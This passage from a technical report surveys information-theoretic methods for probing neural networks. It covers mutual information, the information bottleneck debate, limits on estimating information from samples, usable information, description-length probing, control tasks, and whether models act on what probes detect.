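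Greenspan and colleagues list a related failure, a *dangerously irrelevant* feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Parity is an extreme case, because no bit can be discarded safely. They respond that researchers must carefully choose which behaviours to preserve. This would expose the problem for parity, but choosing correctly is harder for a harmful behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They also accept that some failures may show that worst-case guarantees are unattainable for a particular network.

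## Measuring the information that a layer holds

Renormalisation needs a scale that separates detail from what matters, and researchers have to construct one for networks. Information theory doesn't need such a scale to measure what a layer keeps. The *mutual information* between a layer's activation and the input is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The same measure applies to an activation and a label, such as the input's parity.

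### Mutual information in a small network

For two variables X and Y, the definition is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y. It stays the same if X and Y are swapped, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

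If the inputs to the two-bit network from the start of the report are fair coin tosses, the input X has an entropy of 2 bits. The hidden activation T is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The input determines the activation, so H(T | X) is zero and I(X; T) is 1.5 bits. The other half bit is lost because the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same activation.

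The label Y, which is 1 if the two bits differ, has an entropy of 1 bit, and the activation determines it, so I(T; Y) is 1 bit. The second hidden unit is positive only on the input 11, where the label is 0. The label is 1 for two of the other three inputs, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty when the unit is not positive. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so this unit alone holds 0.31 bits about the label.

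### Why a layer cannot add information

Each layer computes its activation from the previous layer alone, so it can only keep or lose information. This is the *data-processing inequality*. For successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on,

I(X; Y) ≥ I(T₁; Y) ≥ I(T₂; Y) ≥ …

If a layer gives every input a different activation, each activation in principle identifies its input. The layer therefore holds exactly as much information about every label as the input does.

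Mutual information is a poor guide to what a network has computed. For example, four fair random bits hold one full bit of information about their parity before any network processes them. In a network that outputs the parity correctly, every layer holds that same one bit, including the layers before the one that computes it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Researchers had been training probes on these vectors to find out how much grammar the model had learned. Pimentel and colleagues proved that if no two sentences or positions produce the same vector, the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This assumption is mild, because sentences are countable while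 the possible vectors form a continuum, though the proof ignores the limited precision of real machines. The result of a perfect probe would therefore depend only on the language, so it would reveal nothing about BERT.

The same reasoning applies to mathematical ability. As Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a problem with a single correct answer already contains all the information about that answer. Training cannot add to that information, but can make it easier to extract.

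### The claim that networks fit first and then compress

Mutual information with the input looked more promising, because a layer can at least lose some of it. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that a good layer should keep what the input reveals about the label and discard the rest. In their *information bottleneck* theory, the ideal layer minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets the value of a bit about the label relative to a bit about the input. A plot of I(T; Y) against I(X; T), called the *information plane*, shows each layer as a point that moves during training.

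Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, made such plots for small networks that sorted 12-bit inputs into two classes. The layers had between 2 and 12 units and used the tanh activation function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each unit's value fell into, and calculated the mutual information over all 4,096 possible inputs. They repeated this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

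The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs, then slowly lost information about the input for most of the remaining thousands. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches of examples. Once the training error is small, they argued, differences between batches push the weights almost at random, which erases details that the label doesn't depend on. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. But in their networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label, which complicates this explanation.

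### What the bins measured

The true mutual information did not change in these experiments. Tanh is strictly increasing, so for almost all weights, each input produces a different activation in every layer. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X; T) is therefore log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* and show that the measured curves approach this constant as the bins get smaller. If the inputs vary continuously, the true value is infinite.

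A small change to the two-bit network shows how much the estimate depends on the bins. If the first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + 1.001x₂), the inputs 01 and 10 give activations of 1.001 and 1. The layer now holds 2 bits about the input instead of 1.5, although the output changes by at most about 0.001. Bins of width 0.1 put both activations in the same bin, so the estimate is still 1.5 bits. Multiplying the unit's activation by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it puts the two activations in different bins and raises the estimate to 2 bits.

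*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) traced the compression to tanh. In the paper's simplest example, a single unit computes tanh(wx) for a Gaussian input x. As the weight w grows from zero, the unit's outputs spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall in the two end bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. With ReLU, the positive outputs keep spreading as w grows, so the estimate never falls.

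Their experiments on full networks tested each part of the theory:

- They reproduced the two phases with tanh, but the compression disappeared when they switched to ReLU. The same happened with larger networks trained on handwritten digits and a different way of estimating mutual information.
- Tanh networks compressed just as much when every training step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression.
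- Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing.
- When 70 of a linear network's 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network did lose information about those 70. It did so while it was fitting the data, and its total information about the input rose.

Goldfeld and colleagues then looked for a setting in which compression could really occur. They added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. This made nearby activations hard to tell apart and the mutual information finite. In one example, a single unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, three of which share a label. While the four activations are far apart, the unit holds 2 bits of information about the input. Training pushes the three activations with the same label together, and the information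 falls to 1.5 bits when two have merged and 0.81 bits when all three have.

The same clustering explained the compression in a noisy version of the original tanh network, which reached 97% test accuracy. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the clusters and the compression almost disappeared, and accuracy was 98%. In networks without noise, the binned estimate also fell as activations of the same class moved closer together. The earlier plots therefore showed a real change in the distances between activations during training, not a loss of information.

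Binning is unreliable in larger layers, even for measuring clustering. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit, and nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had their own combination of bins. The binned estimate stayed almost constant during training, although distances between activations showed that the later layers were separating the classes.

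### What is still defended

The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) finds that most studies observe the fitting phase, but compression is less common than the first reports suggested. It attributes compression to geometry and concludes that networks can generalise well without compression.

Supporters point to later experiments with other estimators. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Schwartz-Ziv's dissertation, lists several that found compression in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Gabrié and colleagues also found compression with ReLU when the input contained irrelevant information, and that a 2023 analysis found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. These results refute the idea that compression occurs only with tanh. They don't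 show that compression improves generalisation, and for deterministic networks the estimates still depend on how the researchers blur the activations.

Binary networks avoid this problem because their units take only two values, so the mutual information is finite without bins or noise. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studied such networks on small tasks and concluded that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. Some evidence even suggests that compression accompanies worse generalisation. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) found compression mostly on the training data, and found that early stopping, a standard way to avoid overfitting, tends to end training before compression begins.

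Later work has not supported the information bottleneck as an explanation of why ordinary networks generalise. It remains a reasonable training objective for networks that contain noise or store values coarsely, as Saxe and colleagues acknowledge.

### A limit on every method that uses samples

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could list every possible input, but for images or text researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples. Goldfeld and colleagues' error bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an average error below about 0.8 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), even for their small noisy networks. They used 4 million because adding more did not change the results.

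McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no cleverer method can remove this difficulty in general. Consider any method that takes N independent samples of a pair of variables and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. Suppose that, whatever the distribution, the bound is correct with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the number the method returns is, with probability at least 0.96, at most

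2 ln N + 5 nats

For one million samples, ln N is about 13.8, so the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits, the method can almost never certify more than 47. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 9 × 10¹³ samples, and certifying 1,000 bits would take more than 10¹⁴⁹.

The proof uses the fact that samples from a distribution over very many values rarely repeat. The mutual information of two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. A million draws from 10¹⁴ equally likely values contain a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. If all the draws are different, they could have come from that distribution, whose entropy is 46.5 bits, or from one with thousands of bits of entropy. The method's bound has to hold in both cases, so it can't exceed 46.5 bits.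 McAllester and Stratos generalise this argument by replacing the unlikely values of any distribution with a limited number of equally likely ones, a change that N samples would almost never reveal.

The theorem covers only methods that must work for every distribution. Someone who knows the input distribution and can prove that a layer gives each input a different activation can calculate the mutual information without samples. Estimates without a guarantee can also exceed the limit and happen to be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose such an estimate, the difference between two estimated entropies, which is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

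### Why a yes-or-no label escapes the limit

With a million samples, a method that works for all distributions can certify at most 47 bits of information. It therefore can't certify that a layer preserves a whole ten-token prompt drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, which has an entropy of 156 bits. But a layer can hold at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no label, which is far below the limit.

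The definition I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T) shows where the difficulty lies. A lower bound on the mutual information requires a lower bound on H(Y) and an upper bound on H(Y | T). The first is practically impossible to get from samples if Y has an enormous number of possible values, but easy if it has two, because counting how often each occurs is enough. A probe provides the second, because its cross-entropy is never smaller than the true conditional entropy. Therefore

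I(T; Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

Suppose the label is 1 for half of the inputs, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on 10,000 held-out examples. The estimated lower bound on the layer's information about the label is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. We can account for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a cap on the loss. Mixing 1% uniform guessing into the probe's predictions before measuring the 0.3 bits, as in the bounds for language models, caps the loss on each example at 7.7 bits. The true cross-entropy is then below 0.42 bits with 99% confidence, so the layer holds at least 0.58 bits about the label. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network, but the examples must be independent draws from the distribution of interest.

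The guarantee is also about an average over inputs. If a label is 1 for only one input in a million, its entropy is about 0.00002 bits, so no layer can hold more information than that about the label. A layer could identify a rare and dangerous kind of request perfectly, and the measured information would still be close to zero.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. For English parts of speech, which have an entropy of 3.61 bits, the probe on BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, had a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits. Subtracting these from the entropy gives mutual information estimates of 3.38 and 3.22 bits, so context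 adds little information about part of speech.

In Turkish, however, the probe on BERT's vectors did worse, with 0.36 bits against 0.23. BERT's vectors can't hold less information, because under the uniqueness assumption each one determines its word and therefore the word's fastText vector. The probe, trained on about 38,000 words, had failed to extract all of the information. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested.

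A low estimate therefore doesn't show that information is missing. A linear probe on four random bits can't predict their parity better than guessing, so it gives a lower bound of 0 when the true value is 1 bit. The zero is still a useful indication of how hard the parity is to read from the raw bits, and the definition of *usable information* includes the probe's limits.

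## Probes of limited power: usable information and code length

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network on many inputs, and store the activation at a chosen layer with a label for each input, such as a word's part of speech. They then fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, and measure its accuracy or cross-entropy on held-out inputs. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Other common probes are small networks with one or two hidden layers.

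### When the probe learns the task itself

A high score may be due to the probe and not the network being probed. For example, the four-bit parity network from the start of the report could serve as a probe with one hidden layer. It gives the right answer for every string when applied to the raw bits, which no other network has processed.

Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 probes with hidden layers. Of these, 591 ranked the right answer among their top ten guesses for at least 95% of the training examples, but 426 of them did so for less than 10% of the test examples. A probe that has memorised which label usually goes with which word can still do well on held-out data, because the same words appear in both sets.

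In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this kind of memorisation. They probed for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it for every occurrence of the word. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

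| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so its extra power went almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably do so.

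Selectivity can also rank two layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity is lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe guess their tags.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model is a pure lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that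 success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Success also depends on how easily an activation reveals which word it belongs to, as the two ELMo layers show.

Researchers now adapt controls to the shortcuts in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run recovers the answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The paper measures AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. In the layers it focuses on, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

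### How much a probe can memorise

A probe with few weights can't memorise many random labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, turn this into a bound. If N labels are independent fair coin tosses and the trained probe can store at most P bits, its expected accuracy on its own training data is at most

½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

The predictions can share at most P bits with the labels, and accuracy above one half requires a minimum amount of information per label.

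An accuracy well above this limit need not come from knowledge in the network, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues argue, because the probe itself may be able to express the rule that the labels obey. For example, a probe with a hidden layer of 20 units can compute the parity of 20 bits with 441 weights, which take 14,112 bits to store at 32 bits each. On all 1,048,576 strings, the bound limits such a probe to an expected accuracy of 57% for random labels, but with the right weights it scores 100% on parity. Its selectivity would be at least 43 points, even though its input is just the raw bits. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that an activation genuinely encodes a property.

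The bound also can rule something out only if the probe stores less than about 0.72 bits per label. A linear probe with 4,000 weights of 16 bits each would need at least 89,000 labels to meet this condition, and Zhang and colleagues had at most 20,000 per task. The probe's effective capacity may be much smaller than its storage, but effective capacity is hard to measure.

They also trained probes on a network with random weights. On true-or-false questions, these probes scored 51% to 54%, close to guessing. On a deduction task with four possible answers, where guessing would give 25%, they scored 35%, 55% and 57% at three levels of difficulty. The paper's claim that the random network does no better than guessing is therefore wrong for this task, although the trained network did much better, at 89% to 100%.

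*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses a different capacity bound for a probe whose last layer takes ten numbers as input. Cover's theorem implies that such a layer can fit every labelling of at most 11 points in general position, fewer than the 48 questions in the smaller class of the data. But the bound covers only the last layer, and the whole probe has 53,781 weights. The researchers therefore also held each of the 48 questions out of training in turn, and the probe generalised to 29 of them.

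### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the probe's limits part of the definition of information. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The *usable information* that an activation T holds about a label Y is

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in the family can achieve without the activation, and H_V(Y | T) is the lowest they can achieve with it. The family must include predictors that ignore the activation, such as a linear probe with zero weights, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

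The parity of four fair random bits shows how much the choice of probe family matters. The best prediction without seeing the bits is a probability of 1/2, which has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. A linear probe on the raw bits can't improve on this. Its cross-entropy is a convex function of its weights, so any point with zero slope in every direction is a global minimum. When all the weights are zero, the slope for each weight is the average of (1/2 − parity) × bit, which is zero because parity is uncorrelated with any single bit. The usable information is therefore 0 bits, although the mutual information between the bits and their parity is 1 bit.

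A linear probe can recover parity from the hidden layer of the parity network. The layer's four units compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1), ReLU(s − 2) and ReLU(s − 3), where s is the number of ones, and the parity is a weighted sum of these values. The probe can multiply that sum by 10 and subtract 5, which gives log-odds of 5 for odd strings and −5 for even ones. Its cross-entropy is then about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. A linear probe gets 0 bits from the first unit alone and about 0.08 bits from the first two together.

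Usable information can thus rise from one layer to the next, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. In principle, an encrypted text holds the same information about its topic as the original, but in practice a reader can use only the decrypted version.

### Estimating usable information from samples

Xu and colleagues also prove that samples can give a reliable estimate if the family is simple enough. The estimate uses the lowest average losses that the family achieves on N independent examples, with and without the activation. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it differs from the true value by at most

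4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The theorem uses natural logarithms and assumes that no log-probability in the family exceeds B in absolute value. R is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the family's log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. It typically shrinks like 1/√N.

Suppose a linear probe predicts a yes-or-no label, and limits on its weights and inputs keep its log-odds between −5 and 5. Then B is about 5 and R is at most 5/√N. With 99% confidence, the error is at most 0.76 bits for 10,000 examples and 0.076 bits for a million. The first bound is nearly useless because the label has at most 1 bit of entropy.

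This is a guarantee about one network's activations, averaged over the distribution from which the examples came. It can also show that no probe in the family would do much better. Showing this requires finding the best probe on the sample. Standard methods can do so for linear probes because the problem is convex, but Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, point out that success is not assured for large families such as language models.

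### Charging for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for the complexity of the probe as well as its errors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had a trained probe, the length of the message would be the probe's total cross-entropy on the labels. He doesn't, so the message also has to convey the probe, directly or indirectly. The total length of the message is the *description length* of the labels given the activations.

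With the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution α over weights, and training produces a distribution β instead of a single value for each weight. The description length is

KL(β‖α) + the average cross-entropy of the labels for weights drawn from β

More precise weights take more bits to encode. If α is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 takes about 5.5 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 8.8 bits. An unnecessary weight can keep the distribution α, which takes no bits.

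With the *online code*, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training method, then proceed block by block:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

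For example, suppose Alice has 16 yes-or-no labels, and the value of one unit in the layer always equals the label. A simple probe counts how often the unit and the label have agreed. After k agreements in k examples, it predicts another agreement with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2).

| Labels sent | Probability of each correct label | Cost of the block (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
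| 3 to 4 | 3/4 | 0.83 |
| 5 to 8 | 5/6 | 1.05 |
| 9 to 16 | 9/10 | 1.22 |

The total is 5.1 bits. If the unit instead agreed with exactly half of the labels in each block, the probe would always predict 1/2, and the labels would take the full 16 bits to encode. A probe trained on all 16 examples in the table could encode them in 1.3 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the 5.1-bit total and this figure, here 3.8 bits, as the code length of the probe itself.

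They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags, using about 950,000 training labels and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell of the table gives the result for the real tags, then for the control tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
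| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still required a much longer code. On the first layer, the online code used about 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.54 per random tag. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

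The probe's setup affected code length less than accuracy. With eight of the ten probe designs tried on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but code length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. For labelling phrases from the first layer, the trained network gave 86.4% accuracy and an online code of 570 kilobits, compared with 77.6% and 1,081 kilobits for the random one. For deciding from the second layer whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the trained network, but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one, at 54.3 against 56.8 kilobits.

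A probe can give a short code even when the probe, rather than the network, computes the property. The probe for 20-bit parity needs at most 14 kilobits for its weights, which can then replace about 1,049 kilobits of labels. If training found these weights, the code from the raw bits would be very short, although a layer that had already computed the parity would allow an even shorter one. We therefore need to compare a probe on the layer with a probe on the input before crediting the network.

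### What a layer adds to its input

A simple comparison takes the score of a probe on the activation and subtracts the score of a probe on a baseline, such as the input or word vectors. This difference can understate what the activation adds. Suppose a label consists of two fair coin tosses, and the baseline holds the first while the activation holds the second. A probe on either one scores 1 bit, so the difference is zero.

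Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give one probe both the baseline B and the activation T, and another only the baseline. The difference estimates

I_V(T → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, T)

In the example, the probe given both the baseline and the activation extracts 2 bits and the probe given only the baseline extracts 1, so the activation adds 1 bit. This comparison no longer penalises the activation for lacking information that the baseline already provides.

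With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline is therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already held. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack remains readable in much deeper layers than simple subtraction suggests. For names and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors does not change the trend across layers.

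A score also has an upper limit set by the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a *floor*, the best possible prediction from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a *ceiling*, the best possible prediction from the full input. Scores are values of R², the share of a quantity's variance that a predictor explains. The gap between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

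(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The best weight for each study depends on its reported sampling variance and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the network must infer. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor used only the sampling variances. Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance mattered more.

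| R² for the largest network | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell because the new data contained less information about the target. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, since its measured gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The share of headroom stayed stable even though the network's predictions got worse relative to the best possible. Its prediction error was within 3% of the best possible on the original data, but more than twice the best possible on the changed data.

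Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, which had reported that language models represent where places are, where the pieces are in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and what kind of person the user is. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but for others the text explained most of the score. These results depend on which inputs count as simple. For real data, researchers also have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low inflates the share.

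### Matching the probe to what reads the layer

The amount of usable information depends on the chosen family of probes, and description-length probing also requires choosing one. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a layer encodes a property. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the choice should follow from the research goal. For instance, a researcher building an external monitor can use any probe that the monitor could run, but has less freedom when studying what the network itself could use.

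For questions about the network itself, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activations. To probe for syntax, the paper uses an attention head with newly trained weights, because attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that see several words at once. The probe computes attention weights between words and converts them into probabilities for possible syntax trees.

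They estimate that an English sentence holds on average 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, which used one matrix for both queries and keys, as earlier studies had in effect done, recovered at most 23 bits, so those studies probably underestimated how much syntactic information attention could use.

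This principle removes some of the arbitrariness, but the result still depends on which component the researcher chooses. A final linear layer can extract no information about the parity of four raw bits, while a feed-forward step with four hidden units can extract the full bit. A low score for one component doesn't mean the information is lost, because a later layer may be able to extract it.

A probe with the same architecture as a component shows what that component could extract with suitable weights, which may be far more than it extracts with the weights it learned. When Pimentel and colleagues used the attention weights that BERT's trained heads compute, none of the heads came close to producing a syntax tree.

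## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that a layer holds information in an accessible form, but not that later layers use it. Suppose the four-bit parity network had a fifth hidden unit that copied the first input bit and had an outgoing weight of zero. A linear probe on the hidden layer could read that bit perfectly, but changing the unit's value would not affect the output.

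### Information that the task doesn't need

Trained networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a control task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

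The probes did about equally well on both groups of networks. For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, they scored 82.4% after ordinary training and 82.2% after the control training, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the gain over guessing came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the word vectors started from random values instead, the scores fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two groups.

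In a synthetic version, the networks had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings. This insertion was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, so spare capacity may partly explain the result.

Large models hold even more information that their task does not require. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) asked three vision-language models to say in one word whether a certain object was in an image. Linear probes on the hidden states could also read, with near-perfect accuracy, the colours, sizes and materials of objects that the question never mentioned. This information was irrelevant to that answer, but keeping it is useful in a model that might have to answer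 a follow-up question about any object.

### When the answer falls short of the probe

Sometimes a model fails to act on the information even when it is relevant. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four audio-language models on recordings of people speaking the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. They placed each model's performance on a scale from its performance with only a transcript to its performance with a transcript and a written note describing the intonation or emotion.

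Linear probes on a late layer of the model DeSTA2.5-Audio extracted the full 1 bit of usable information about whether a clip was a question. But the model answered "statement" for every clip, which put it at 0% on the scale. The other three models reached 30% to 36%. Probes extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits from them, so a weaker representation may explain part of their shortfall. Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the eleven combinations of model and task as underuse. At the other end of the scale, Audio-Flamingo-3 reached 92% on acted emotions.

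They also edited the late-layer state by adding a multiple of the difference between the two classes' mean states. This shifted the odds between the two answers as expected in all 18 combinations tested. With a strong enough edit, the number of target-class clips the models recognised reached its maximum in 15 of the 18. However, strong edits also made the models give the target answer for some clips of the other class. Adding this difference can therefore bias the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the unedited model uses it to tell the clips apart.

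A probe's result can also differ from the model's answer because the two rest on different definitions. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) studied how strongly audiobook narrators emphasised each word, on a three-level scale. The language model Qwen3.8 27B received only the text.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0 |
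| Linear probe on the model's word vectors, without context | 62.9 |
| Linear probe on the model's best layer | 66.7 |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6 |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0 |

The answers do reflect some context. On words that readers emphasised in some places and not in others, the answers with 500 examples closed about 63% of the gap between a probe given no context and the probe on the best layer. The best layer holds more information about context than the answers show, and recalibrating the answers raised their overall accuracy only to 62.3%. However, the labels came from the pitch, loudness and timing of one reader's voice. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model's answers most likely reflect a plausible reading of the sentence rather than that reader's delivery. A probe learns the intended definition from its training labels, whereas the model has to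 infer it from the prompt.

Asking a model what it will do can predict its behaviour better than a probe does. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients. The best probe predicted which of them the model would avoid in a given dish with 83.8% accuracy. Always predicting the more common outcome gave 65.0%, and a predictor based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient gave 77.4%. Asking the model which ingredients it would use gave 87.8%.

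### Removing a property from the activations

A more direct test is to remove a property and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete the directions in the activations that the probe relies on.
3. Repeat until a new probe scores at most one percentage point above always guessing the most common label.
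4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations.

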